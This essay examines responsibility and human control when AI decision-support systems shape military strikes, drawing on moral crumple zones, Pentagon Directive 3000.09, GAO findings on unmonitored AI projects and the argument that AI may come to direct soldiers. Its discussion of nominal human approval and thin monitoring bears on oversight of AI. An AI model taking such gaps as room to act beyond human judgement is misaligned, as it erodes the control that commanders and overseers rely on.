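In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Accounts at the time stressed the operators' errors, but a light on the control panel had misled them into thinking an open valve was closed.

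A later case fits her description. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put one person in the car to monitor a system that rarely required intervention, and she had been watching a video on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

Elish describes where blame tends to fall, and her argument doesn't excuse every operator. The Uber driver could have watched the road. A fair inquiry asks what each person could have changed. On the reported facts, responsibility for Minab would be spread widely:

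| Who | What they could have changed |
|---|---|
| Managers of the intelligence databases | Whether the 2019 observation reached the targeting record |
| Leaders who ordered the pace of the assault | The time available to check each target |
| Officials who cut civilian-protection staff | How many people were looking for schools |
| Suppliers and buyers of the software | Whether it flagged old records or blocked their use |
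| Officers who approved the strike | Whether to demand a new check first |

The officer who approved the strike may have had less room to act than anyone else in the table, but is the easiest to identify. An organisation can reduce this unfairness by also recording who set the number of targets per day, who accepted the age of the data, and who waived a warning, so that the officer's name isn't the only one in the approval log.

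### What policy and law require

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and because it governs weapons, it largely doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. In May 2026, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing new threats and lessons from Iran, as The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports. His examples included a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch, so an update could well loosen the requirement for some weapons.

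A separate Pentagon memo from 2021, which officials treat as guidance, calls for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring of AI more broadly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether their systems would be monitored continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is too small to represent all the projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The shortage of supervisors is better established. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February.

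The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, whether or not they use AI, and an AI's recommendation doesn't fulfil that duty. The law sets no minimum time for these checks, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. An attacker could therefore argue that a fast campaign made closer checks infeasible, but that argument is weak when the attacker chose the pace.

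In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that decision-support systems can help people comply with the law by giving them better information about civilians. But it insists that these systems must support human judgement rather than replace it, and suggests that militaries may need to design them for decisions at human speed. This goes further than requiring approval, because it would limit how fast the software may give people recommendations. Such a limit is also harder to follow in a war, where each side fears that the other will decide faster.

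Diplomats have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines these as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input, and calls for treaty negotiations. According to Banner and Backbone, a conference in Geneva failed in November to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty after Russia objected, and chose weaker wording with 2028 as its horizon. A treaty that used Human Rights Watch's definition would probably not have covered Maven, because people approved the strikes. To cover nominal approval, negotiators would have to define what an approval must involve.

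### Centaurs and minotaurs

Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect machines to direct people in many human-AI teams in war. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), published in the US Army War College's journal, compares these teams to the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. Advocates of human-AI teams in war often compare them to centaurs, with a human head directing a powerful body.

Sparrow and Henschke point out that computers have improved faster at analysis and planning than robots have at climbing stairs, searching a house or crossing a ditch. An army that gives each job to the human or machine that does it best may therefore end up with AI choosing the moves and soldiers carrying them out. Competition could lead to the same result if the side whose machines decide faster tends to win. They add that if an AI's directions would bring more soldiers home alive, a commander who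 insists on human direction has to justify the extra deaths.

One reply is that following directions differs from being under command, since a driver who follows satellite navigation still chose the destination. The distinction holds for the driver because he can ignore a turn and lose only a few minutes. A soldier told to move left immediately, by a system with a wider view of the battlefield than his own, has a strong reason to obey and no time to evaluate the instruction. His freedom to refuse may be as nominal as a 12-second approval.

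An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post replies differently, arguing that the commander stays the sole decision-maker because people define the mission, the boundaries, the rules of engagement and the conditions for stopping. Machines then make local decisions within those limits, as ShakeAlert does. But the article also has AI classify targets, rank threats and generate courses of action at headquarters. A commander who receives all of this ready-made keeps the authority to decide but may have little practical control, so the proposal is closer to fitting Sparrow and Henschke's prediction than to rebutting it.

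The prediction is easier to challenge on the evidence. AI systems have beaten pilots in simulated dogfights, but a simulator supplies reliable information and an enemy who follows its rules. In a real town, the enemy sends false signals, sensors fail, and a database may list a school as a barracks. Nobody has shown that an AI directs soldiers better than a good officer under those conditions. The duty to accept its directions depends on its saving lives, so that duty does not yet apply.

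The law also limits how far an army could let AI direct its soldiers. Soldiers must refuse plainly unlawful orders, and they can't recognise one if they are given only coordinates. So the army would at least have to tell them what the target is and how recently someone looked at it, and give them a way to stop.
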